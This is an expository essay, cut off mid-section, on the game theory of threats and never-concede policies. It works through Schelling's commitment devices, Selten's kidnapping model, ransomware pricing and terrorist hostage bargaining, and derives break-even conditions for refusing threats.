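# When refusing every threat loses: undeterred, automated and precommitted threateners

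## Threats, refusal policies and why refusal can deter

If everyone in a district knows that one family never pays ransoms, a kidnapper who wants money and has thought it through will leave that family alone, since holding one of its members would bring him only risk. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied this kind of protection since the 1950s, under headings such as bargaining, deterrence and blackmail. But the family's reputation doesn't protect a hostage whose kidnapper has never heard of it, or wants revenge more than money, and that hostage may be killed because of the same refusal that kept his relatives safe.

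### Terms

A *threat* is a declared plan to harm someone unless that person concedes something, where the threatener plans the harm only to get the concession. The *target* is whoever faces the threat and must concede or refuse. The *demand*, c, is what the target loses by conceding, which can exceed the amount the threatener asks for. *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains that a target that hands over $10,000 may lose far more than $10,000, because others learn that the target pays. The *harm*, h, is what the target loses if the threatener carries out the threat, and the *execution probability*, e, is the chance that the threatener carries out a refused threat. A target that refuses therefore expects to lose e × h.

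A target with a *never-concede policy* refuses every threat, whatever the demand and the harm. The policy makes most sense for a target with many possible threateners. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* compares this target's position to that of a government that does not negotiate with terrorists.

A policy of refusing threats is easier to announce than to keep when a relative has been kidnapped, so much of the literature is about *binding*, which means making it impossible to depart from a policy later or attaching a penalty to doing so. The standard illustration comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the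 house is worth to him, so a seller who can see the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

Targets can use the same device. Schelling remarked in his later book *The Strategy of Conflict* that a penalty for paying blackmail can protect potential victims if it is severe and certain enough. In the 1956 essay he also raised the idea of a law, which he called "perhaps impractical", that would confine a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred, so that the kidnapper could reach nobody willing to pay.

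### Threats and warnings

A lender that says it will repossess a house if the mortgage goes unpaid is giving a warning rather than making a threat. Like a threat, the warning announces a harm that depends on what the borrower does. But repossession recovers some of the lender's money, so the lender would do it even if the announcement never persuaded any borrower to pay. A borrower who resolves never to give in to such announcements therefore deters nothing and loses the house.

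Writers distinguish threats from warnings in different ways. Reichberg and Syse (2018), in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, borrow an example from the philosopher Martin Gunderson. A dancer who tells his partner that he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time is warning her; if he says he will do it intentionally, he is threatening her. By that standard the lender is making a threat, because repossessing a house is intentional. Schelling looked at incentives instead. Someone who says he will fight if attacked is only reporting what he would want to do anyway, whereas someone making the distinctive kind of threat promises an act that he has no incentive to perform "either before the event or after". Schelling's distinction is the useful one for deterrence, because a refusal can discourage only people who would have no reason to do the harm without the hope of a concession.

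*Extortion and trade negotiations* expresses this as conditions on payoffs, measured against a default in which nobody makes a threat. Surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter and worse than the default for the victim. Carrying out the threat must leave the extorter worse off than dropping it would, and worse off than in the default. The lender does not meet these last two conditions.

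What counts as the default is often debatable, though. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests "what you would have done if you were just maximizing your own utility" and notes that, by this definition, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency counts as extortion of a pure egoist, who would by default have walked past. Few people would want the egoist to adopt a policy of never conceding to that law.

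Some threateners hope for a refusal. Taking up a point of Robert Nozick's, Reichberg and Syse describe a leader who has always coveted a piece of land and says he will annex it unless his neighbour withdraws its forces. A refusal would give him the pretext he wanted. By the definition above, he has issued a warning in the form of a threat, but his neighbour may be unable to tell which it has received, because the words are the same in either case.

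### The game, solved backwards

The basic game has three moves. The threatener decides whether to threaten. If he does, the target concedes or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat or withdraws it. The threatener gains g from a concession, loses s by setting up the threat, and loses k by carrying it out.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
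| Threat, target concedes | g − s | −c |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener withdraws | −s | 0 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener carries it out | −s − k | −h |

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a numerical example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. For simplicity, the essay leaves out the cost of making the threat; suppose it is $50.

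Game theorists solve such a game from the last move to the first. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing, so she withdraws. Bob can work this out, so he refuses and keeps his $1,000. Alice can predict his refusal, and since a threat would only lose her $50, she makes none. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) reaches the same result in a model where the threatener cannot commit to his last move in advance. In that model, a threat cannot extract money if carrying it out would leave him worse off.

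People do extract money with threats, so that chain of reasoning must often fail, usually at its last step. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener. He listed four ways a threatener can overcome this: bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or either be irrational or appear to be.

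All four raise the target's estimate of the execution probability. If Bob decides each case separately, he compares the $1,000 demand with an expected loss of e × $10,000 and pays whenever he thinks Alice is more than 10% likely to press. In general, such a target concedes when c is less than e × h. Alice makes the threat because she foresees that Bob will reason this way.

Now suppose that Bob will refuse whatever happens, and that Alice knows it. Her threat can't earn her the $1,000. It costs her $50 for certain and another $500 with probability e, so she expects to lose $100 if e is 10% and $550 if she is sure to press. Her expected loss, s + e × k, is positive at every value of e, so Bob's policy can deter her even if he believes she would press. Devices that make her more likely to press may frighten a calculating target into paying, but they only increase her expected loss against a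 target that never pays. As the political scientist Branislav Slantchev notes in *National Security Strategy* (2014), a threat leaves its maker worse off if it fails, and a known policy of refusal guarantees that it fails.

The resources Alice needs to set up a threat matter even when they are small. If she needed none and always withdrew after a refusal, she would lose nothing by trying, and Bob could expect to keep receiving idle threats.

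Alice can be deterred without being certain that Bob will refuse. If she thinks he will refuse with probability r, threatening is worthwhile for her only when (1 − r) × g is greater than s + r × e × k. With the numbers above, if Alice is sure to press, a probability of about 63% is enough to deter her. If she would press only one time in ten, it takes about 90%.

Bob's difficulty is making Alice believe that. Without binding, he would rather pay than refuse once she has made a threat with e above 10%, and Alice knows this. Slantchev's example of a crisis between two sides shows what binding can be worth. Each side can escalate or hold back. If both escalate, each loses 5; if only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1; if neither does, nothing changes. In the equilibrium that Slantchev considers the reasonable prediction, each side escalates with probability 20% and expects to lose 0.2.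 A side that first makes its own retreat visibly impossible gains 1, because the other then backs down. If both have cut off their retreat, each loses 5.

### The kidnapper's version

The game theorist Reinhard Selten applied backward reasoning to kidnapping in 1976. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates his game and then extends it. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and names a demand D. The family offers an amount C between 0 and D. A low offer may provoke the kidnapper into killing the hostage against his own interest. Selten set the probability of this at a × (1 − C/D), where a is between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the kidnapper decides whether to release or kill the hostage based on his own interest. The police catch him with probability q in either case.

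A cool-headed kidnapper always releases the hostage, since killing brings no money and a punishment at least as bad if the police catch him. The family therefore has reason to pay only because of *a*, the probability that the hostage is killed if they offer nothing. Let *W* be the family's loss if the hostage dies, *q* the probability that the police catch the kidnapper, and *X* his loss if they catch him after a release. The family meets any demand up to *aW* / ((1 + *a*)(1 − *q*)), the kidnapper asks for that much, and kidnapping is worthwhile for him if *aW* / (1 + *a*) is greater than *qX*. As *a* falls towards zero, the ransom does too, and the motive for kidnapping weakens.

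In Selten's model, the family decides what to offer after the abduction. If it had committed beforehand to offer nothing, the kidnapper could expect only losses, from the risk of capture if he releases the hostage and from the costs to him of the killing if he loses his temper. Selten set the cost of preparing the kidnapping at zero, but the risk of capture plays the same role as s, so a kidnapper who knows of the policy does not attempt the kidnapping.

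The formulas also give the family's average loss if the kidnapper acts despite the policy. It is aW if the family refuses and aW / (1 + a) if it pays, after allowing for ransoms that the police recover. With a at 10% and W at $1 million, refusing loses $100,000 and paying loses about $91,000. The gap is small because this kidnapper knows what the family fears and sets his demand accordingly. It would be wider if he asked for less. The $100,000 is also only an average, and one refusal in ten ends with the hostage's death.

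### Where deterrence fails

In these solutions, the threatener wants only the concession and reasons correctly about how to get it. He learns that the target will refuse while he can still hold back, and he controls to the end whether the harm is carried out. If any of these conditions fails, the threat may still arrive. The target then refuses, as its policy requires, and with probability e suffers the harm that the policy was meant to prevent. A target without the policy could have avoided that risk by giving up c.

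Schelling wrote in 1956 that genuine obstinacy may be a target's best defence because it is more convincing than a pretence, but that if it fails to persuade the threatener and he commits himself, "both sides lose". He added that the time to show obstinacy is before the threatener commits. Better prediction does not settle who commits first. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, or he might verifiably commit to the harm, and the target would foresee that and give in. The essay finds no obvious solution even in this case.

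| What deterrence needs | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener wants only the concession and reasons correctly | Other aims or poor reasoning | A captor who cares more about revenge than ransom |
| The threatener knows that the target will refuse | Ignorance of the policy | A kidnapper new to the district |
| Someone who wants to avoid a pointless harm still controls it | Automatic execution: a *self-executing threat*, whose harm follows unless someone acts to stop it | A bomb on a timer whose maker has left |
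| The threatener learns of the policy while still free to hold back | Prior commitment: a *precommitted threatener*, who has bound himself to carry out the threat if the target refuses | A gang leader who has already sworn before his men to kill an unransomed hostage |

An *undeterred threatener* is one who threatens even though the target will refuse. The *undeterred share*, u, is the fraction of potential threateners who are undeterred. The *break-even share* is the value of u at which refusing and conceding leave the target equally well off.

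## Calculating the expected loss from never conceding

A target that never concedes keeps what it would have conceded, but is exposed to harm from the threats it still receives. The break-even formula below compares the two. It follows from the definitions already given by simple arithmetic and is not a published result. It starts with the case in which every threatener makes the same demand and can do the same harm.

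### When the demand is fixed

Suppose a target always concedes and everyone knows it. Every potential threatener then has a reason to threaten it, and it loses c to each of them. If the target never concedes, only the undeterred share, u, threaten it. Each of them carries out the refused threat with probability e and does harm h, so for each potential threatener the target loses u × e × h on average. Refusing is cheaper when

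u × e × h < c, which is the same as u < c / (e × h).

The right-hand side is the break-even share. It is 10% when the demand is 10, the harm is 100 and threateners always carry out a refused threat. With 100 potential threateners, the target loses 1,000 if it always concedes. If it always refuses, it loses 500 when five of them are undeterred and 2,000 when twenty are. If undeterred threateners carry out only half of their refused threats, the break-even share rises to 20%.

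The e in this formula has to describe the threateners who still come after the policy has deterred the rest, and they may be more dangerous than the average. Suppose that ten of the 100 have bound themselves to carry out their threats, while the other ninety would do so one time in ten and stay away from a target that refuses. Among the ten who still threaten the target, e is 100%, so the break-even share is 10% and the two policies have the same expected loss. Using the average execution probability across all 100, which is 19%, would put the break-even share at about 53% and make refusal look like an easy choice.

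If e × h is smaller than c, the formula gives a share above 100%, and refusing loses less on average than conceding even if it deters nobody. For example, if Alice pressed her button only one time in twenty, Bob would be paying $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of $500. A target that decided each case separately would refuse such a threat anyway. A never-concede policy therefore makes a difference only when e × h is above c, where each refusal that fails to deter has a higher expected loss than conceding.

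### Counting the extra threateners

The formula is awkward to use because nobody can easily count the people who considered a threat and thought better of it. An equivalent version asks how many additional threateners a habit of conceding would attract for each undeterred one. Call that number m. For every undeterred threatener, refusing costs e × h, and conceding costs c for him and another c for each of the m who follow. Refusing is cheaper when

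m > (e × h) / c − 1.

In the example where the threat is certain to be carried out, refusing is worthwhile only if conceding would attract more than nine extra threateners for each undeterred one. If the probability that the threat is carried out is 50%, the threshold is four. For a demand of 10, these thresholds change with the harm as follows:

| Harm | Break-even share, e = 1 | Extra threateners needed, e = 1 | Break-even share, e = 0.5 | Extra threateners needed, e = 0.5 |
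|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 10% | 9 | 20% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99 | 2% | 49 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 999 | 0.2% | 499 |

This version requires only the difference in the number of threats under the two policies, so it doesn't have to assume that every potential threatener would approach a target that concedes. The size of that difference is an empirical question, and a target usually has to choose a policy without knowing the answer.

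The lower rows describe real threats. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) discusses Jigsaw, a program that locked a victim's files and demanded a fixed ransom of between $20 and $150, depending on the version. It deleted some of the files every hour and all of them after 72 hours. For a victim with files worth $15,000 and no copies, a $150 demand would put the break-even share at 1%. Refusing would make sense for that victim only if a record of paying would attract more than 99 extra attacks for each one that would have come anyway.

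### When the kidnapper chooses the demand

A threatener who can do 100 units of harm has little reason to ask for only 10 if the target would pay more. The size of the demand is the main subject of the kidnapping game that Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, set out. As before, the kidnapper demands D, the family offers C, and a low offer provokes him into killing the hostage with probability a × (1 − C/D). The police catch him with probability q, and a family whose hostage he has released then gets its money back. Iqbal and colleagues give these payoffs:

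| Outcome | Kidnapper | Family |
|---|---|---|
| No kidnapping | 0 | 0 |
| Hostage released for C, kidnapper escapes | C | −C |
| Hostage released, police catch the kidnapper | −X | 0 |
| Hostage killed, kidnapper escapes | −Y | −W |
| Hostage killed, police catch the kidnapper | −Z | −W |

All the letters stand for positive amounts, and Z is at least as large as X.

If a = 0.25, W = 100 and q = 0.2, a family that offers nothing has a 25% chance of losing 100, so its expected loss is 25. A family that pays a ransom of 25 in full gets the hostage back for certain and has a 20% chance of recovering the money, so its expected loss is 20.

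The family might also try to bargain. If the kidnapper demands 25 and the family offers 20, it saves 5 but runs a 5% risk that he kills the hostage. Its expected loss is 20.2, slightly more than if it had paid in full. Haggling is therefore slightly too risky to be worthwhile at a demand of 25, but it is worthwhile at any higher demand, which limits what the kidnapper can ask. The general formula for that limit, aW / ((1 + a)(1 − q)), gives the same figure, since 25 / (1.25 × 0.8) is 25.

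He asks for 25 because he does worse by asking for more. If he demands 30, the family's best reply is to offer 17.5, which leaves a risk of about 10% that he kills the hostage. Allowing for that risk and for the police, he can expect to keep about 12.5 in ransom, compared with 20 if he demands 25. If he demands more than roughly 42, the family's best reply is to offer nothing.

Whether he attempts the kidnapping depends on how much he would lose if captured. Suppose X is 50. He expects to gain 10 from a family that pays, because on average he keeps 20 in ransom and loses 10 through the risk of capture. He expects to lose at least 10 if the family never pays.

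### Why refusal looks better in Selten's game

The break-even share follows from the two expected losses. For each potential kidnapper, a family that pays loses aW / (1 + a), and a family that refuses loses u × aW. Refusing is cheaper when

u < 1 / (1 + a).

In the example, the break-even share is 80%. Since a lies between 0 and 1, the break-even share in this game is always above one half, so a family that could deter half of its potential kidnappers would do better on average by refusing. The number of extra kidnappers that paying must attract for each undeterred one is a. In the example, one extra kidnapper for every four undeterred ones is enough, compared with nine for every undeterred one in the fixed-demand case.

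Neither W nor q appears in the condition. A family that fears the death more can expect to pay proportionately more, so a higher W raises both losses by the same factor. According to Iqbal and colleagues, a better chance of catching the kidnapper raises the ransom, because a family that expects to recover its money will hand over more. The higher ransom and the better chance of recovery cancel out. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) adapts Selten's game to ransomware and includes a variation in which victims cannot recover the ransom. Under that variation, the kidnapper in the example would ask for 20 instead of 25, and paying would still cost the family 20.

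The break-even share also stays the same in the extended game that Iqbal and colleagues analyse, where the police are more likely to catch a kidnapper who has killed his hostage than one who has let the hostage go. It would no longer hold if killing became the safer choice for the kidnapper. He might then decide to kill even when cool-headed, and refusing would be far more dangerous than *a* indicates.

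The family in the example still gains 5 by paying because it can haggle, so the kidnapper has to keep the demand low enough that a slightly smaller offer isn't tempting. If he could make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, he could charge up to 31.25. Paying that would leave the family with an expected loss of 25, the same as refusing, and the break-even share would be 100%. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* describes the same outcome for ransomware, where criminals in a take-it-or-leave-it game can set the ransom arbitrarily close to what the files are worth to the victim. It adds that they may do well to ask for a little less, citing research on how people respond to such offers.

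"Paying" here means paying only when the demand is worth meeting. A family that had promised to pay any amount would face demands limited only by its wealth. The kidnapper stops at 25 because the family would start to bargain or refuse if asked for more, so being able to refuse limits the demand even for a target that expects to concede.

### How much of the harm the threatener charges for

The break-even share is 10% with the fixed demand and 80% in Selten's game because it equals the fraction of the expected harm that the target hands over when it concedes. If a threatener demands as much as he can, the target loses only slightly more by refusing him than by conceding, even if he is undeterred. Deterring a few other threateners makes up the difference. If he demands a small sum and the harm is enormous, each refusal that fails to deter loses the target far more than conceding would have.

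One reason a threatener might ask for less than he otherwise could is that the target has no more to give. Cartwright and colleagues show that when a victim can't afford the ransom in Selten's formula, the criminal asks for whatever the victim can afford. If the family in the example can raise only 5, it loses 4 on average by paying and still loses 25 by refusing, so the break-even share drops from 80% to 16%.

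The family would also have fewer kidnappers to deter. With expected takings of 4, a calculating kidnapper would stay away unless X were below 20. If X is 50, as before, no calculating kidnapper targets even a family that pays, and the only kidnappers it meets are undeterred. A refusal policy then exposes the family to the risk without deterring anyone. Governments have sometimes tried to create this situation by limiting what families can pay. The *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics* entry *Ransom Kidnapping* (2015), by Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, concludes that such limits make kidnapping less frequent but may increase deaths and affect how long abductions last.

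A threatener may also demand little because he doesn't know whom he is threatening. Cartwright and colleagues consider a criminal who can't tell two kinds of victim apart. Suppose some victims have files worth 100 to them and others have files worth 1,000, with a and q as before. The criminal can ask everyone for 25, which they will all pay, or for 250, which only the victims with the valuable files will pay. He earns more from the high demand if these victims make up more than 10% of the total.

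Suppose a victim has files worth 1,000 and refusing costs it 250 on average. If the criminal asks for 250, paying costs it 200 and the break-even share is 80%. If he asks for 25, because most of the people he attacks have little to lose, paying costs it 20 and the break-even share is 8%. For the same victim, a refusal policy that would be sensible against a criminal who targets large firms is therefore a bad one against a criminal who attacks everybody and sets his price for the majority.

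### What attackers learn about their targets

Ransomware attacks have become more targeted. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) describes older programs that infected people indiscriminately and asked for a fixed sum low enough for nearly anyone to pay. Newer attackers pick large organisations, spend days or weeks inside their networks, and read shareholder reports and private financial documents to estimate the highest ransom the organisation would pay.

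Ryan and colleagues adapt Selten's game to these attackers and change how they react to a low offer. Selten's kidnapper may release the hostage even if the family offers nothing, but an attacker in the new version who receives nothing always leaves the data encrypted, since he only has to walk away. He accepts an offer C above zero with probability (C/R)^k, where R is his demand and k measures his aggression. (The paper calls k a, but Selten's a cannot exceed 1, while k can be any positive number.) If the decryption key always works, an attacker who knows the value of the data can charge k / (1 + k) of that value.

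That fraction is also the break-even share, because refusing now means losing the data for certain. It is high for an aggressive attacker, but only a third at k = 0.5. Selten's lower limit of one half therefore comes from his rule about the kidnapper's temper. But under both rules, a demand close to the target's limit makes the loss from refusing relatively small.

The attacker who earns the most in this model has an aggression of about 4.7 and a key that works 82% of the time. He can charge a victim about 67.5% of what its data is worth. A victim that pays still has an 18% chance of losing the data, so its expected loss is about 86% of the data's value, which is the break-even share.

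These figures assume that the attacker estimates the data's value exactly. If he thinks the data is worth a tenth of its real value, he asks for a tenth as much. The victim's cost of paying then falls to about 25% of the real value, and most of that remaining cost comes from the risk that the key fails. Errors of that size are rare among attackers who do their research. In the model, about one demand in six is more than 15% too low when the attacker invests the profit-maximising amount in research, and more than 63% too low when he invests nothing.

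When the attacker overestimates the data's value, the victim also suffers, even if it is willing to pay. If the overestimate is 20%, the victim's best response is to offer what it would have paid anyway, and the attacker abandons the negotiation 57% of the time. The victim's expected loss is then about 94% of the data's value, so being willing to concede saves it very little.

The model leaves out another reason to expect a refusal policy to work better against targeted attacks. An attacker who has spent weeks reading a firm's internal documents has a fair chance of finding out that it never pays, and he has a large investment to lose if he misjudges its policy. Someone who sends the same program to a million addresses is unlikely to know any victim's policy and loses almost nothing on each refusal. The indiscriminate attacker probably combines the two conditions under which rigid refusal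 leads to large losses, since his demands are small relative to the harm and few of his attacks depend on what any one victim has resolved to do.

### Costs that the comparison omits

Both versions of the calculation count each potential threatener once. In practice, a target that pays may hear from the same person again, or from others who have heard about the payment. If each concession has a 50% chance of bringing another identical threat, the target can expect to pay twice for each initial threatener, so c is effectively 20 instead of 10, and the break-even share in the first example doubles to 20%. Any threats already counted in m should not be included in c as well. Repeated threats also make a refusal easier to keep to. Cartwright and colleagues note that a single victim has no credible reason to refuse a ransom worth paying, but that governments and firms facing repeated attacks may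 have one, because a refusal can build a reputation that deters later criminals.

Some of these later threats target other people. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* models firms that attackers may breach over several periods. In the model, when one firm pays, future attacks become more likely on the other firms as well as on itself. The break-even formula counts only the target's own losses, so it understates the total loss that paying causes.

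The same problem weakens refusal for a small target that attackers can't tell apart from its neighbours. Suppose 1,000 similar firms face indiscriminate attackers, with the demand at 10, the harm at 100 and certain execution. If one firm stops paying, the attackers' income falls by 0.1% and they carry on. That firm's own u is close to 100%, and it loses 100 instead of 10. If all 1,000 stopped paying, most of the attackers might give up, and every firm could come out ahead. Cartwright and colleagues make a related point about victims who spend money on preventing attacks. A government that is always the target gets the full benefit of deterrence, but when separate firms and individuals deter attackers, most of the benefit goes to other potential victims, which is one argument for outside intervention.

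Averages can also mislead when a single loss would be ruinous. Suppose a firm has total assets of 105 and faces one potential threatener, who would demand 10 or destroy 100. By the formula, refusing is better if the chance that he is undeterred is below 10%. But a firm left with 5 may not survive. Economists often represent such aversion to large losses by using the logarithm of wealth in place of wealth, so that losing half of one's wealth is equally bad at every level. On that scale, losing 100 is about 30 times as bad as losing 10, and the break-even share falls to about 3.3%. An attacker who understood the firm's position would raise his demand, which would push the break-even share back up, but one who had set his price in advance would not.

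A large target can still find refusal reasonable on these terms, because its losses are spread over many threats and none of them destroys it, but it should expect some losses. If each of 100 potential threateners has a 5% chance of being undeterred, and undeterred threateners always carry out a refused threat, the expected loss from refusing is half that from conceding, but the target is more than 99% likely to suffer the harm at least once. For a government, that harm may be the death of a hostage who had no say in the policy. Selten's W is the family's loss, not the hostage's, and someone judging the policy on the hostage's behalf might use a much larger number. If the kidnapper set his ransom by what the family would pay, the larger number would raise the expected loss from refusing without raising the ransom, and the break-even share would fall.

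Conceding has an additional cost when it doesn't reliably prevent the harm. If a concession fails with probability f, the target loses c + f × h each time it concedes, and the break-even share becomes

c / (e × h) + f / e.

In the first example, a 20% failure rate raises the break-even share from 10% to 30%. The effect is smaller in Selten's game because victims who expect failures won't pay as much. Cartwright and colleagues add a chance that a victim loses its files even after the criminal has released them. With a failure rate of 20%, the demand falls from 25 to 20. Paying then costs the victim 36 on average, and refusing costs 40. The cost of refusing includes the chance that the files are damaged even if the criminal releases them without payment. The break-even share rises from 80% to 90%.

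These failures are accidents. Ryan and colleagues explain that attackers encrypt files in a hurry to avoid detection, and victims usually discover the damage only after they have paid. A criminal might also take the money and release nothing. Cartwright and colleagues show that a criminal who would gain by doing so ends up worse off if victims can foresee it, because they stop paying and he no longer has a reason to attack. They mention the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, whose publicity spread the belief that paying was pointless. A victim who pays an attacker that releases nothing loses both the ransom and the files, so refusing is better even if it deters no such attacker.

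## Threateners with other aims, poor reasoning or no knowledge of the policy

Several governments have announced that they never negotiate with terrorists who take hostages, but terrorists still take them. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not to Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to commit to such a policy in advance. Although the terrorists in the game are calculating, a pledge not to negotiate deters them only under fairly demanding conditions.

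### What a no-negotiation pledge depends on

Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe how the game runs. The government moves first and decides how much to spend on protection, which makes it more likely that an attempt to seize hostages fails outright. The terrorists then consider their chances of seizing hostages and of winning concessions afterwards, and they attack if they expect to gain. The game has four possible endings:

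- the terrorists do not attack;
- they attack but fail to seize anyone;
- they seize hostages and the government concedes;
- they seize hostages and the government refuses.

To put the terrorists' decision in symbols, let θ be the probability that the attempt fails and r, as before, the probability that the target refuses. Let G be their net gain from a concession, A their payoff from a failed attempt and B their payoff from a refusal. They attack when

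θ × A + (1 − θ) × [(1 − r) × G + r × B] > 0.

If the terrorists are certain of a refusal, r is 1 and G drops out. If A and B are also both negative, the terrorists have no reason to attack.

Sandler and Arce list four assumptions behind this result and consider each one doubtful in practice. The terrorists must believe the pledge. They must gain only from concessions. The government must know in advance what it would lose by refusing. Protection must be strong enough to prevent attempts from succeeding.

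If the other conditions held completely, protection would hardly matter, because terrorists who wanted only concessions and were certain of a refusal would leave even an unguarded target alone. Protection becomes important when they doubt that the government will refuse. For example, if G is 100, A is −20, B is −10 and the terrorists put the chance of a refusal at 80%, holding hostages is worth 12 to them on average. They then attack unless protection foils more than 37.5% of attempts.

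A government can't know in advance how much harm a refusal will do, because it doesn't know whom the terrorists will seize. Suppose meeting a demand would do the government 10 units of harm, and breaking its pledge would do another 50 by damaging its reputation. It will refuse as long as the expected harm from refusing is below 60. If the captors hold someone whose death would do it 100 units of harm, it would rather give in. Economists call such a policy *time-inconsistent* because the government had good reason to announce it but no longer wants to follow it once that person is taken.

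Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments that were among the firmest advocates of refusal but were willing to make concessions. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot in May 1974. Terrorists who see this pattern have a reason to look for hostages valuable enough that a government would break its pledge. A moderately strong pledge may therefore change whom terrorists take hostage without stopping them from taking hostages.

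Sandler and Arce mention two ways to close that gap, a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for conceding. Either would keep the government to its word even when the hostage was very valuable. A government that expects to face more terrorists also has reason to protect its reputation, and Lapan and Sandler examine that incentive in a version of the game with several periods. According to Laster (2013), in *Calculating Terror*, their results suggest that a reputation for never conceding might be worth building, but they do not analyse the longer game in detail.

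### Threateners who gain from a refusal

A threatener who meets a refusal expects to lose s + e × k, the cost of setting up the threat and perhaps carrying it out. Some threateners have gains to set against these losses. Let b be what the threatener gains from having made the threat, such as publicity, and v what he gains from carrying it out, such as revenge. He threatens a target that he knows will refuse when

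b + e × v > s + e × k.

In the hostage game, this is the case in which B is positive.

The two kinds of gain affect the target differently. If b is greater than s, the publicity alone makes the threat worthwhile, and the threatener may have no wish to harm anyone. Hostage-takers of this sort might hold the world's attention for a week and then release their captives. The target can't deter them, but it may not lose much by refusing, since e is low. If v is greater than k, the threatener prefers to do the harm once the target has refused, so e is close to 1. Strictly speaking, he is giving a warning rather than making a threat, but a target that can't tell the two apart will refuse him anyway.

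Terrorists can gain from a threat even when the target refuses to concede. Sandler and Arce note that a fanatical group may take hostages even if it believes the pledge to refuse, because a failed attempt or a refusal can still advertise its cause or bring its members martyrdom. In 2006 the political scientists Kydd and Walter distinguished five strategies of terrorism, three of which can succeed without any concession: provoking a government into a violent overreaction, spoiling a peace agreement, and outbidding rival groups by showing greater commitment. A group competing for recruits may gain more from killing a hostage than from collecting a modest ransom.

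Criminals can also benefit from a reputation for ruthlessness. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, carrying out a threat makes a threatener's later threats more credible, and members of the mafia may gain authority by doing so. But it also makes others less willing to cooperate with him, and the essay's guess is that the overall effect on his reputation is bad for him in most cases.

Whether it is a mistake to refuse threateners who can't be deterred depends on what they would do if the target conceded. Laster builds on a 2008 model by Nax in which terrorists are either "kidnappers", who take hostages only if they expect the government to bargain, or "killers", who always take hostages and kill them even if the government meets their demands. Refusing to bargain deters kidnappers. It doesn't deter killers, but bargaining wouldn't save their hostages, so the possibility of facing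 killers is no reason to concede.

The break-even calculation should therefore leave out killers and count only the undeterred threateners whom a concession would satisfy. Suppose there are 100 potential threateners, the demand is 10 and the harm is 100. Twelve of the threateners are undeterred and certain to carry out a refused threat, and five of those twelve are killers. Refusing loses 1,200, while conceding loses 1,500, made up of 1,000 in payments and 500 in harm from the killers. Refusing is better here even though the undeterred share is 12%, above the break-even share of 10%, because only seven of the twelve would be satisfied by a concession.

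Zartman (2003), in *Negotiating with Terrorists*, draws a similar line between contingent terrorists, such as kidnappers and hijackers, who seek a bargain, and absolute terrorists. He considers some absolute terrorists beyond negotiation but regards others, whom he calls conditional absolutes, as potentially negotiable. A never-concede policy works best against threateners who want only a bargain. It does the most harm when a threatener would accept a concession but is also content with a refusal, because the policy fails to deter him and rules out the concession that would have stopped him.

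Publicising the policy or proving that it is binding does not deter these threateners, because they already expect a refusal. A public stand-off may even give them more of the attention they want. Less coverage would reduce b. A reputation for ruthlessness earns money only from targets who pay, so its value depends on what other targets do. If every likely target refused, that part of v would disappear, but one target's policy has little effect on it.

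Protection can deter people whom a pledge to refuse does not. Suppose a group gains 15 from a refusal and loses 20 if its attempt fails. Even if it knows the target will refuse, it attacks unless protection foils more than about 43% of attempts. If the group also gains from failure, because its members want to die for the cause, no level of protection deters it, although protection still reduces the number of attacks that succeed.

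Such a group may also switch targets. Sandler and Arce model terrorists who gain even from a failed mission and choose between a business target and a tourist target. Spending more to protect one target makes an attack on the other more likely. They report that when airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists immediately turned from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping. Protection can therefore lower the undeterred share that one target faces while raising the share that another faces.

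### Threateners who miscalculate or act in anger

If Alice is sure to press her button after a refusal, she leaves Bob alone once she thinks he is more than about 63% likely to refuse. If she is too impulsive to think about the $500 that pressing it would cost her, she needs to be 95% sure of a refusal before she stays away. Even then, she has no reason to spend $50 on the threat if she knows that Bob will refuse.

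A mistake about Bob is more dangerous. Suppose Alice counts her costs correctly but thinks Bob may be bluffing when he says he will refuse, and puts the chance of a refusal at 50%. She expects to gain $200, so she makes the threat. Bob refuses, she presses the button, and she is $550 poorer while he has lost everything. A known policy of certain refusal therefore still deters a threatener who underestimates what the threat will cost her, as long as she expects it to cost something, but it fails against one who misjudges the target's resolve.

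Anger can also defeat deterrence by making the threatener want to do the harm. In the terms used above, v rises above k, perhaps for only an hour. Pauly and McDermott examine this possibility in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). They start from the old puzzle of why anyone should fear a nuclear threat when a leader who expects massive retaliation would be irrational to carry it out.

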